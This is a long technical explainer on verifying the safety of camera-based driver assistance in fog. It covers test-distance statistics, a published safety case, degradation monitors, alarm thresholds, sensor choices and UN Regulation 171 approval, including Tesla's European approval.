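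To show that an event occurs less than once per 100 million km, a manufacturer must drive 300 million km without one. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would take 30 years. A single event raises the required distance to about 474 million km. Even a system with half the maximum allowed event rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing the 300 million km without an event.

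A crash-free test record also partly reflects the test drivers, who are usually more alert than customers. Counting the model's dangerous errors instead of crashes separates the model's performance from the drivers' and requires fewer kilometres. For a limit of one such error per million km, 3 million km are enough. This method requires someone to search the recordings for silent errors.

Scenario sampling reduces the distance further by testing only the relevant situations. Suppose a car meets a stationary vehicle in dense fog once per 100,000 km. To keep the resulting collisions below one per 100 million km, the system may fail in at most one of every 1,000 encounters. By the same rule, 3,000 encounters without a failure are enough to show that it meets this limit. If each encounter takes 1 km, the test covers 3,000 km instead of 300 million km.

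The saving depends on the analyst knowing how often the encounters occur and on the tested encounters resembling those on the road. In the earlier example with light and dense fog, raising the share of dense fog from one encounter in ten to two in ten would double the rate of harm, even though the test results would stay the same. Road driving is still needed to find unlisted triggers and to measure how often the known ones occur.

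A software update weakens all of this evidence because the kilometres belong to the old version. Strictly, the count starts again from zero. Developers can save part of the evidence by running both versions on the same stored scenarios:

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version behaves differently)

If the old version fails in at most one in 1,000 encounters and the new one behaves differently in at most one in 1,000, the new version fails in at most two in 1,000. This bound is useful for a small correction but hardly at all for a retrained network that changes its output almost everywhere. An unchanged average miss rate does not show how often the two versions behave differently, because the update may have corrected 50 old misses and introduced 50 new ones.

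After release, a large fleet can cover the required test distance quickly. A million cars that each drive 15,000 km a year cover 300 million km in about a week. But customers then bear the risk of the test, and a week in July would include little of the fog that is common in winter.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. For the fog case, the main claim might be that cruise control stops the car for a stationary vehicle whenever visibility is at least 100 m. The developer would have to support separate claims about the detector, the brakes and the speed limit in fog, and state the assumptions behind each test.

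Borg and colleagues published a complete example for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. When the radar indicates that a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check and a few plausibility rules.

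The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, and consists of 34 documents, datasets and other items. Its main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements are appropriate | A hazard workshop and a formal inspection by the project partners |
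| The data are sufficient | Checks for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy |
| The model meets the requirements | Tests on 208,884 images by engineers who had not developed the model |
| The component works in the whole system | 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with random changes of up to 10 percent |

The second network, an autoencoder, handles inputs outside the training data. It compresses the part of the image with the detected object and then reconstructs it. Because it learned to do this on training images, a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK then does not brake and leaves the situation to the driver. Borg and colleagues justify this by arguing that a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system missed but cannot counteract needless braking. The safety case includes no trial with drivers to support the claim that they can brake for a missed pedestrian.

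The independent tests show what this filter costs.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, SMIRK exceeds the limit for false detections. With the filter, it fails the written requirement to succeed in 99 percent of sequences. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets every requirement, but the results table uses a looser limit that allows 3 percent of sequences to fail.

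Within 80 m, the filter removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. That ratio would be different on a real road, because 97 percent of the test images contain a pedestrian. More worryingly, 2,546 of the correct detections it removed were of the only adult man in this test set, a construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so his unfamiliar clothing is a plausible cause. SMIRK also ignores a rejected pedestrian for the rest of the approach, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can find the same person a tenth of a second later.

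The filter could not help with the stopped vehicle in the fog either, because it examines only objects that the detector has already found. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise in recognising nightfall or heavy fog, but Borg and colleagues abandoned it because it could not distinguish small unfamiliar objects from pedestrians.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians but still hit the pedestrian in two. Both runs counted as passes because the criterion was only whether the car braked. In one, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Immediate braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the car's speed to about 3 m/s, so the car must have braked late. The reported delay is zero, but it is measured from the radar's collision warning, so it would not show whether the warning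 itself was late.

Borg and colleagues limit their claim to a rural road in clear daylight, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The only other objects in the tests were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, and all pedestrians had the same radar signature. The safety case therefore covers none of the sensor disturbances in an assessor's catalogue. Extending it to fog would need new requirements, training data and tests, and the argument that the driver can brake for a missed pedestrian would have to hold even when the driver cannot see the pedestrian either.

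## How the system can detect its own degradation and hand back control

In the fog case, the camera image barely shows the stopped vehicle but clearly shows the fog. Degradation detection identifies when sensing has become too poor and triggers a warning or another response.

The system can warn the driver about the fog kilometres before the obstacle, but a warning about the obstacle itself would come too late. The camera recognises the obstacle at 60 m. The warning would have to come 171 m before it if the software needs 0.5 seconds to raise the warning, the driver responds 2.7 seconds later (about the average for announced takeovers) and the car then needs 75 m to stop.

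### Measuring the quality of the image

Software can estimate visibility from the road markings, because fog reduces the contrast of distant markings more than that of near ones. If a marking 40 m away has 55 percent of the contrast of an identical one 20 m away, then e^(−20b) = 0.55, which gives an extinction coefficient b of 0.03 per metre and a visibility of 100 m. The method needs no other vehicle in view. It fails when snow covers the markings, and it measures only the fog around the car, so it cannot detect a denser bank 300 m ahead.

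Dirt on the lens requires a different check. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained networks to label every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best network in their main comparison labelled 94.0 percent of pixels correctly. An earlier method that classified small tiles reached 87.4 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier method used the full collection of 76,448 images, only 5,000 of which are public.

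The public images come in sequences of seven or eight frames from the same scene. The original split put frames from the same sequence into both the training and the test set, so a network could score well on scenes it had been trained on. Beránek and colleagues made a new split. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones, mostly because people disagree about how transparent a smear is.

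Even if the figure of 94 percent is correct, it is little help in judging whether the classifier would detect dirt that hides the stopped vehicle. At 60 m, the vehicle covers about 30 by 25 pixels in the example camera's image. If that image has two million pixels, an error rate of 6 percent amounts to 120,000 pixels, 160 times the area of the vehicle. An assessor should ask how often the classifier overlooks dirt in the part of the image where distant traffic appears.

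### Comparing the sensors

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a VW ID.3 fitted with a camera and a lidar, each with its own detection network. A monitor compares the class, distance and size of the objects that the two networks report, but only inside a zone that grows with the car's speed and braking distance. Comparing everything in range would produce constant alarms about harmless mismatches.

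In a car park, the team placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable because the box was in the way, but the monitor had not determined which network was right. The design relies on a majority of independent models, which two disagreeing models cannot provide. The evaluation used only staged scenes and reports no detection rates.

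*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a way to decide which sensor to rely on when the camera and radar disagree. The software predicts the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then treats the sensor that deviates more from the prediction as unreliable. This should work for a sudden splash of mud, but would probably work less well for fog that thickens over ten minutes, because the earlier frames are foggy too.

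Two sensors can also agree and both be wrong. In the fog case, the camera network detects no vehicle and the radar software discards the stationary echo as clutter, so both object lists show an empty lane. Comparing the camera's list with the unfiltered radar echoes would reveal the conflict, but it would also cause false alarms at nearly every bridge.

### Uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs

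The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the network's own confidence. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) measures how much accuracy improves when software rejects images with low confidence. The best network identified the type of wheelchair correctly in 92.1 percent of 194 images. Its accuracy was 96.6 percent among the most confident 80 percent of images and 98.0 percent among the most confident 70 percent. Reaching 98.0 percent meant rejecting 58 images, about 45 of which the network had classified correctly. The numbers will differ for road scenes, but there too the system will reject some correct classifications along with the errors.

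An ensemble runs several detectors on the same image and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. In the simulations of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the spread was greatest when dense fog coincided with poor light. However, detectors trained on similar data can all miss the same vehicle, and the spread is then small.

Other methods compare the network's internal activity with its activity on the training data, and raise an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether this predicts when a detector will miss a person. On ordinary photographs, three established methods had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Detectors often miss people who are small or partly hidden, and pictures of them don't look unfamiliar.

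Their own monitor learns from labelled failures instead. It compares the detector's internal features with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a large difference as a sign that the detector has missed someone. Its AUC was 0.93. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject about 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people, compared with 64.3 percent in all images.

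In images with rain, snow or fog, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, a much smaller gain than on ordinary photographs. The paper's conclusion claims 85 percent for new kinds of images as well, but its results average 34.2 percent over six kinds, including sketches and tattoos. Running DINO also adds a delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure.

Most of these monitors check one image at a time, although failures often build up as rain gets heavier or a sensor gets dirtier. *TRIM* (2026) therefore tracks the internal activity of a lidar detector over time.

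Retraining can also stop a monitor from raising an alarm when the danger is still there. Aslam and colleagues had a person lie down in front of their car, and the monitor for unfamiliar scenes stopped the car. After retraining on the recording, the network recognised the person, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. Retraining on foggy images would make fog familiar in the same way, so the monitor would raise no alarm even though the fog still hid vehicles.

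### Runtime checks against formal rules

A runtime monitor can check the detector's output against explicit rules without examining the network at all. FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment, which Yang and Wang (2025) present in *Taming Silent Failures*, uses rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One example is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

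G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The formula therefore requires the confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 m away. A tool translates the formula into a small program. The monitor in the experiment used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time.

Yang and Wang tested a similar rule in the CARLA simulator, requiring a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector silently broke the requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. With only 31 failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate is wide, from about 79 to 99 percent. In one failure the monitor caught, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

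The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3.6 percent of scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that limit would still allow two false alarms an hour. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult scenarios in which the detector met the requirement, although false alarms seem most likely in fog and glare.

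In both missed failures, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest an extra rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian "statue". A car on the road could not check this rule, because it requires data on which objects are true pedestrians, and only a simulator has that data.

The fog case exposes the same gap. An "if … then" rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false. If the detector never reports the stopped vehicle, a rule about reported vehicles is satisfied all the way to the collision. A rule about speed avoids this:

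G(visibility < 100 m → F[0, 8](speed ≤ 69 km/h))

This rule requires the car to slow to 69 km/h within 8 seconds if visibility falls below 100 m. An attentive driver could stop from that speed within 60 m. The rule depends on the visibility estimate, but it applies even if the detector finds nothing.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 percent of driving minutes are degraded, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the others. In 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours), it catches 95 of the 100 degraded minutes and raises 198 false alarms in the remaining 9,900. The share of alarms that are right is

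95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32 percent

so two alarms in three are false even though the detector looks excellent on paper. The driver experiences more than one false alarm an hour.

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more minutes in which the system is degraded. The table shows invented but plausible settings for one detector. Its last column assumes that the share of alarms drivers respond to roughly matches the share that have been correct.

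| Degraded minutes caught | False-alarm rate | Missed per 10,000 min | False alarms per 10,000 min | Alarms that are right | Degraded minutes caught and heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 198 | 32% | 31% |
| 85% | 0.5% | 15 | 50 | 63% | 54% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 88% | 61% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 50 | 2 | 96% | 48% |

On this assumption, the setting that catches 70 percent protects drivers better than the one that catches 95 percent. Real drivers will not follow the assumption exactly, and the best setting depends on how they actually respond. However, a driver who has learned that the warnings are reliable may assume that all is well when the system gives none, and in the third row it gives none in 30 degraded minutes.

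A developer can improve on a single fixed threshold by taking the driving conditions into account. On a November morning when 20 percent of minutes are degraded, 92 percent of the alarms from the detector in the first row are correct. The software can therefore warn more readily when the wipers are running, the air is near its dew point or the car is heading into a low sun. It can also wait until the signs have persisted for three seconds. The car covers 90 m in that time, so the delay is acceptable for fog that lasts an hour but not for glare at a tunnel exit.

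The threshold should also depend on what the alarm triggers. Let L be the harm from ignoring real degradation, K the harm from responding needlessly, and p the probability that the degradation is real. Responding is better when p · L > (1 − p) · K, that is, when

p > K / (K + L)

If a needless slowdown does a fiftieth of the harm of ignoring degradation, the car should slow down once the probability of degradation reaches about 2 percent. If a needless stop on a motorway does half the harm of ignoring degradation, the car should stop only when that probability is above 33 percent. An alarm that is right 32 percent of the time would therefore justify slowing down, but not quite stopping.

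The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) grades its response by how severely measured sensor values differ from predicted ones. A moderate mismatch puts it into a degraded mode. It makes an emergency stop only when there is a critical mismatch in one essential sensor, or in satellite positioning and lidar at the same time.

### From refusing activation to stopping

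The responses differ in how much time they need and who controls the car meanwhile. The table gives illustrative values for a car at 108 km/h.

| Response | Time | Distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse activation | None | None | No help if the fog begins later |
| Slow to 69 km/h at 1.5 m/s² | 7.2 s | 178 m | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Warn, with an average driver response | 2.7 s | 81 m | The driver may not know what to do |
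| Escalate in three steps of 3 s | 9 s | 270 m | Each ignored step uses up distance |
| Disengage at once | 2.7 s until the driver responds | 81 m | Nobody controls the car in the meantime |
| Stop in the lane at 2 m/s² | 15 s | 225 m | The car becomes an obstacle |

Slowing down is the most useful response in fog because it works even if the driver does nothing, and it gives both the driver and the detector more time. It does little harm if the alarm was false. A developer can combine it with a warning, so that the car is already slowing while the driver works out what is wrong.

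If the system disengages suddenly because of a perception problem, the car can leave its lane before the driver responds. Suppose the car is in a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 m when the system disengages and the wheels straighten. After s metres, the car has drifted s²/2,000 m from its path. If the lane marking is 0.8 m away, the car reaches it after 40 m, or 1.3 seconds, which is half the average response time. A system that can no longer detect distant vehicles can often still detect the nearest lane markings, so it should normally keep steering until the driver has taken hold of the wheel.

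Yang and Wang distinguish three strategies. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, and a fail-degraded system continues at reduced speed and with larger gaps while it alerts the driver. Aslam and colleagues' backup is a rule-based program that groups lidar points into shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles, but they had not yet tested switching to it. Dense fog would weaken the lidar echoes that both this program and the learned detector rely on.

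Schneider, Reich and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) that a system should choose its response based on the current risk and its remaining capabilities instead of always assuming the worst case. If a side camera fails on an empty road, for example, the system may only need to block lane changes. They also note that critics doubt whether even Level 3 systems can perceive far enough ahead to give the driver time to take over.

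Stopping in the lane can still be dangerous. In fog, for example, the next driver has to detect a stationary car. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on American freeways in October 2025 before other vehicles hit them. Driver assistance was reportedly engaged shortly before both crashes. Nobody has established why the cars stopped, and the causes could include a falsely detected obstacle or a driver who had fallen asleep. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car may have to change lanes using its degraded sensors.

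### Sight, sound and vibration

A visual warning can show what is wrong, but only to a driver who looks at the display. A sound reaches a driver who is looking at a phone, though music and other chimes may make it harder to notice. A driver whose hands are in their lap will not feel the steering wheel vibrate, so the seat is a better place for vibration in a hands-off system.

Zhang and colleagues compared 129 studies and found that drivers responded sooner to takeover requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, which supports using more than a display. But the message "Camera visibility reduced" is vaguer than a takeover request, and a driver can understand it and still leave the cruise control at 108 km/h. Drivers in the experiment by Paula and colleagues had more trouble choosing a response than noticing the error, so a warning to slow down is probably more useful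 than one that only describes the camera's condition.

Developers also have to decide how urgent a warning should seem. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the reasons for this change and any studies of its effect on drivers. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes real warnings easier to overlook.

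### Whether cameras are enough

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It introduced a degradation detection system at the same time, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Recognising a poor image became more important without radar to fall back on.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's two reasons for dropping radar. He argued that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal, and that cameras and neural networks should be able to drive because humans drive with their eyes. Cost is another argument, because every extra sensor needs wiring, calibration and repair.

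The argument about noise has some merit, because radar picks up clutter from bridges and signs. Extra sensors can also cause new failures. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected sensor faults into Apollo, driving software that combines cameras and lidar. Interference with the lidar caused an average of 87.4 safety violations and rain on the lens and lidar caused 38.7, compared with 0.4 for darkness and 0.3 for fog. The lidar result shows how much a combined system can depend on one sensor. The fog result depends on how dense the simulated fog was, so it does not show that fog is harmless.

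The comparison with human eyes is weaker. It suggests that cameras may be enough where people drive well, but people drive badly in dense fog and low sun. The comparison is weaker still for a Level 2 car, because the driver is already watching the road and also relies on light. In fog, a camera largely shares the driver's weaknesses, while radar does not.

Tesla has claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means the network uses raw pixel values instead of a processed image, it could preserve faint contrasts that processing would remove, which might also help in fog. It cannot recover detail where pixels are saturated. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

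Tests support adding a second type of sensor, though it has limits. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, dirt on the cameras lowered a camera-only detector's score by 41 percent, but a camera-lidar detector's by only 4 percent. Lidar also supplies its own light. Musk has acknowledged that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard to detect at night, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, which contrasts Tesla's approach with Waymo's 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. In the fog case, less than 3 percent of the lidar signal is left at 60 m, so Jalopnik is wrong to suggest that low visibility has little effect on lidar.

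Radar is therefore the better addition for fog, provided it can tell a stopped car from a bridge. High-resolution radars, which also measure height, make this easier. Musk reportedly conceded in private messages that combining such a radar with cameras would be better than using cameras alone, but said no suitable radar existed. This claim deserves caution because its source, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), repeats a report by Electrek. Learned radar software may also help find more vehicles, but it raised more false alarms in simulation, so Jain recommends ignoring its low-confidence outputs and supervising it with fixed rules.

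Radar can prevent collisions with stationary vehicles that the camera misses only if the software does not discard echoes from stationary objects. In the earlier example, the camera model misses 0.91 percent of stationary vehicles in dense fog, and the driver fails to correct half of those misses. A radar that independently found nine in ten of the missed vehicles early enough for the car to stop would cut the resulting collisions by 90 percent.

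## What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 171 sets minimum requirements for driver control assistance systems (DCAS), its name for Level 2 systems. It leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer and does not require radar or any other particular sensor. The original version, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect in September 2024. Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. Under these rules, a national authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it, a procedure called type approval. EU law has included the regulation since 1 September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

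### System boundaries and sensor limits

How strict a requirement is depends on its wording. The system must meet a "shall" requirement in every relevant test, but it may sometimes fail to meet a "shall aim to" requirement, for example because of an external disturbance. If it does fail, the manufacturer has to explain why and show that the system is still free from unreasonable risk.

System boundaries are the conditions within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist, and any conditions that impair it. The manufacturer must consider a list of possible boundaries that includes fog, precipitation and light. The system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries. If it detects that it has crossed one, it must immediately notify the driver, end its assistance in a controllable way and go into stand-by, where it no longer steers, brakes or accelerates. If it detects that it is approaching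 one, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not quantify.

The wording is stricter for sensor blockage and misalignment, which the system "shall be capable of detecting" if they affect safe operation. The requirement is therefore firmer for slush on the radar cover than for fog. The technical reason is that a car cannot measure a fog bank it has not yet reached, but the driver is also less able to help in fog.

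One clause deals directly with silent failures by requiring the manufacturer to document every declared boundary that the system cannot detect, and to justify to the authority why that inability does not affect safe operation. Suppose a manufacturer declares that its system is not designed for visibility below 200 m, but the software cannot estimate visibility. The manufacturer might argue that the driver will notice the fog and switch the system off. In our fog case, that argument holds only if drivers slow down or switch the system off before the stopped vehicle appears. The regulation does not specify what evidence about drivers the authority should ask for.

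The definition of unreasonable risk also leaves room for interpretation. It compares the system with a manually driven vehicle in similar situations "within the system boundaries". Driving in dense fog might be excluded from this comparison if the manufacturer has declared fog to be outside the boundaries. A separate clause partly addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to describe how it ensures safety if the system stays active outside its boundaries.

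The speed clauses do not solve the problem in the fog case either. The driver's setting or the speed limit determines the system's current maximum speed. Environmental conditions are considered only in defining the speed range for which the manufacturer designed the system, and then only "where relevant". The regulation does not explicitly require the car to be able to stop within the distance at which it can recognise an obstacle.

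### Hands, eyes and warnings

The system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver is looking at areas relevant to driving, which do not include the dashboard. If the driver of a car at 108 km/h looks away and never looks back, the original version allows at most the following times.

| Latest response | Time since the driver looked away | Distance travelled |
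|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 150 m |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 s | 240 m |
| Instruction to take control at once | 13 s | 390 m |
| System starts to bring the car to a stop | 18 s | 540 m |

After 5 seconds, or 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road, the system must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel. The experiment by Paula and colleagues followed older rules, with a prompt after 15 seconds. Even under the current limits, a driver can look at a phone for 4.9 seconds and travel 147 m without a prompt. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, although the manufacturer also needs a strategy for drivers who repeatedly glance away.

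The regulation acknowledges that these systems cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

The rules are less strict for warnings about the system itself. For a detected failure, the system must give at least an optical signal, which a driver looking elsewhere may miss. The manufacturer must also provide free, understandable information about the system's limits and must not mislead customers about its capabilities. UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this information.

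### Audits and physical tests

Much of the approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's documents. The authority has to check that the manufacturer considered cyberattacks, foreseeable misuse, and situations in which a fault-free system creates a danger because it misinterprets its surroundings. The last of these is the central concern of ISO 21448. The manufacturer must also describe how it keeps the vehicle safe when environmental conditions such as dust, water or ice impair the system.

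Under the regulation, the authority must simulate a failure in at least one unit of the system but must not check several simultaneous failures. The documents are therefore more likely than this test to include a case where wet snow covers the radar and blurs the windscreen.

The manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the system can avoid hitting a stationary vehicle on a straight motorway by braking at up to 5 m/s², and the highest speed at which it can do so by braking harder. It declares the feature's maximum speed separately. An approved system that follows traffic at 130 km/h may therefore not stop for a stationary vehicle when travelling at that speed.

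The manufacturer has to provide evidence that the system succeeds in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests. The authority itself needs as few as two runs. If one fails, it repeats the test once, and two successes are enough. If p is the probability of success in each run, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = p² + 2p²(1 − p)

A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing the physical test, but one that succeeds only 70 percent of the time still has a 78 percent chance. The test alone therefore cannot confirm a 90 percent success rate, and the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence.

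The authority then varies the test to check that the system does not change its behaviour unreasonably. For the stationary vehicle, the required variations include another type of vehicle and a larger sideways offset, but not fog or darkness. The authority may add tests in those conditions. It must also check some scenarios that are critical for the driver's control, and the regulation gives the example of an object that is difficult to detect. The authority largely decides for itself how thoroughly to test disturbances.

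### Reports after sale

After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that caused an injury needing medical assistance or set off an airbag or similar protection, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The five-second window covers crashes in which the system switched off just before impact, which could otherwise go unreported. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system contributed to the crash, and if the car needs a remedy, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

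At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report the distance driven with the system, the number of times it stopped the car because the driver did not respond, and the number of times it switched itself off because of failures or exceeded boundaries. The manufacturer does not have to report interventions by the driver. If a driver brakes in time for a vehicle the system missed, that error need not appear in any report, although such cases would show how often the system fails silently.

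The table sorts the main requirements by whether they work when the system does not know that anything is wrong.

| Requirement | Works in a silent failure? | Effect in the fog case |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-by and notice at a boundary | No | Depends on the software recognising the fog |
| Response to a blocked or misaligned sensor | No | Does not apply, because the sensors are clean |
| Avoiding a detected risk of collision | No | Nothing happens if the vehicle goes undetected |
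| Monitoring of hands and eyes | Partly | Helps a distracted driver, but not one who sees only fog |
| Justifying boundaries the system cannot detect | Yes, before approval | The manufacturer has to explain why missing the fog is acceptable |
| Audit of dangers without a fault | Yes, before approval | The missed vehicle belongs in the analysis |
| Crash reports | Yes, afterwards | The authority learns of the case after the crash |

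While the car is moving, nearly all the safeguards therefore depend on the driver or on the system recognising its own problem. The regulation also requires every such car to have an emergency braking system, but this helps only if it detects the vehicle.

### More freedom for the system

Two later versions allow more than the original. The proposal for the first, UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself and lets it skip requests to put the hands on the wheel. UNECE's governing committee adopted the second, the 02 series of amendments, in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The 02 series lets a system overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all types of road, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) by the European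 Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. ETSC opposes the change because a driver can look at the road while thinking of something else.

At the January 2026 session recorded in UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply explains the purpose of the amendments but does not answer the question. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving.

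A further change would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between the directions, and no level crossings or junctions. The same proposal would explicitly require a system to leave active mode at a boundary, except while it is stopping the car for an unresponsive driver. UNECE's working group sent the package to a vote in November 2026.

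### The European approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. Despite its name, it is a driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise, and Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, says the approval was granted under Regulation 171. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay* describes a temporary permit for new technology, which a national authority can grant if the technology is comparably safe. Both accounts can be correct if the permit covers functions that go beyond the regulation. The Netherlands has asked the EU to extend this permit to all member states.

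RDW's test programme covered more than a million kilometres in real-world conditions, according to Fakti.bg's *Another European country approves Teslas FSD*. Even if a particular kind of dangerous event never occurred in one million kilometres, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate would be one event per 330,000 km. For cars driven 15,000 km a year, that rate would mean one event per car every 22 years, or about 45,000 a year in a million cars. Testing over this distance is useful for finding common errors but provides little evidence about rare ones.

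Popa reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore cannot check how RDW judged the boundaries that the system cannot detect, the part of the review most relevant to a silent failure.

Other member states can recognise the Dutch permit without waiting for the EU. Seven states, with only about 12 percent of the EU's population, had done so by the autumn. Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia are among the countries that have approved the system. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 supporting states in late November, after Italy's endorsement.

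An EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. "Three votes short" is correct only for the number of states, and adding three small states would probably not meet the population threshold. The committee discussed the request in October without a vote on the agenda, and its next meeting was postponed to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote at that meeting as only a possibility.

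ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that the EU could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national decision. Another objection is that the system exceeded speed limits, including in 30 km/h zones, in independent checks mentioned by Fakti.bg. Regulation 171 allows a driver to set a speed above the detected limit, but prohibits a default setting that always adds a margin. To judge these cases, an assessor would need to know whether the driver or the system chose the speed.

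### The United States and China

In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with Level 2 steering and speed control. The regulator, NHTSA, can later investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. Manufacturers must also report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA. ETSC says Europe is "driving blind" by comparison because it has no central agency for such crashes. The American approach can reveal failures that no approval test anticipated, but only after customers have encountered them.

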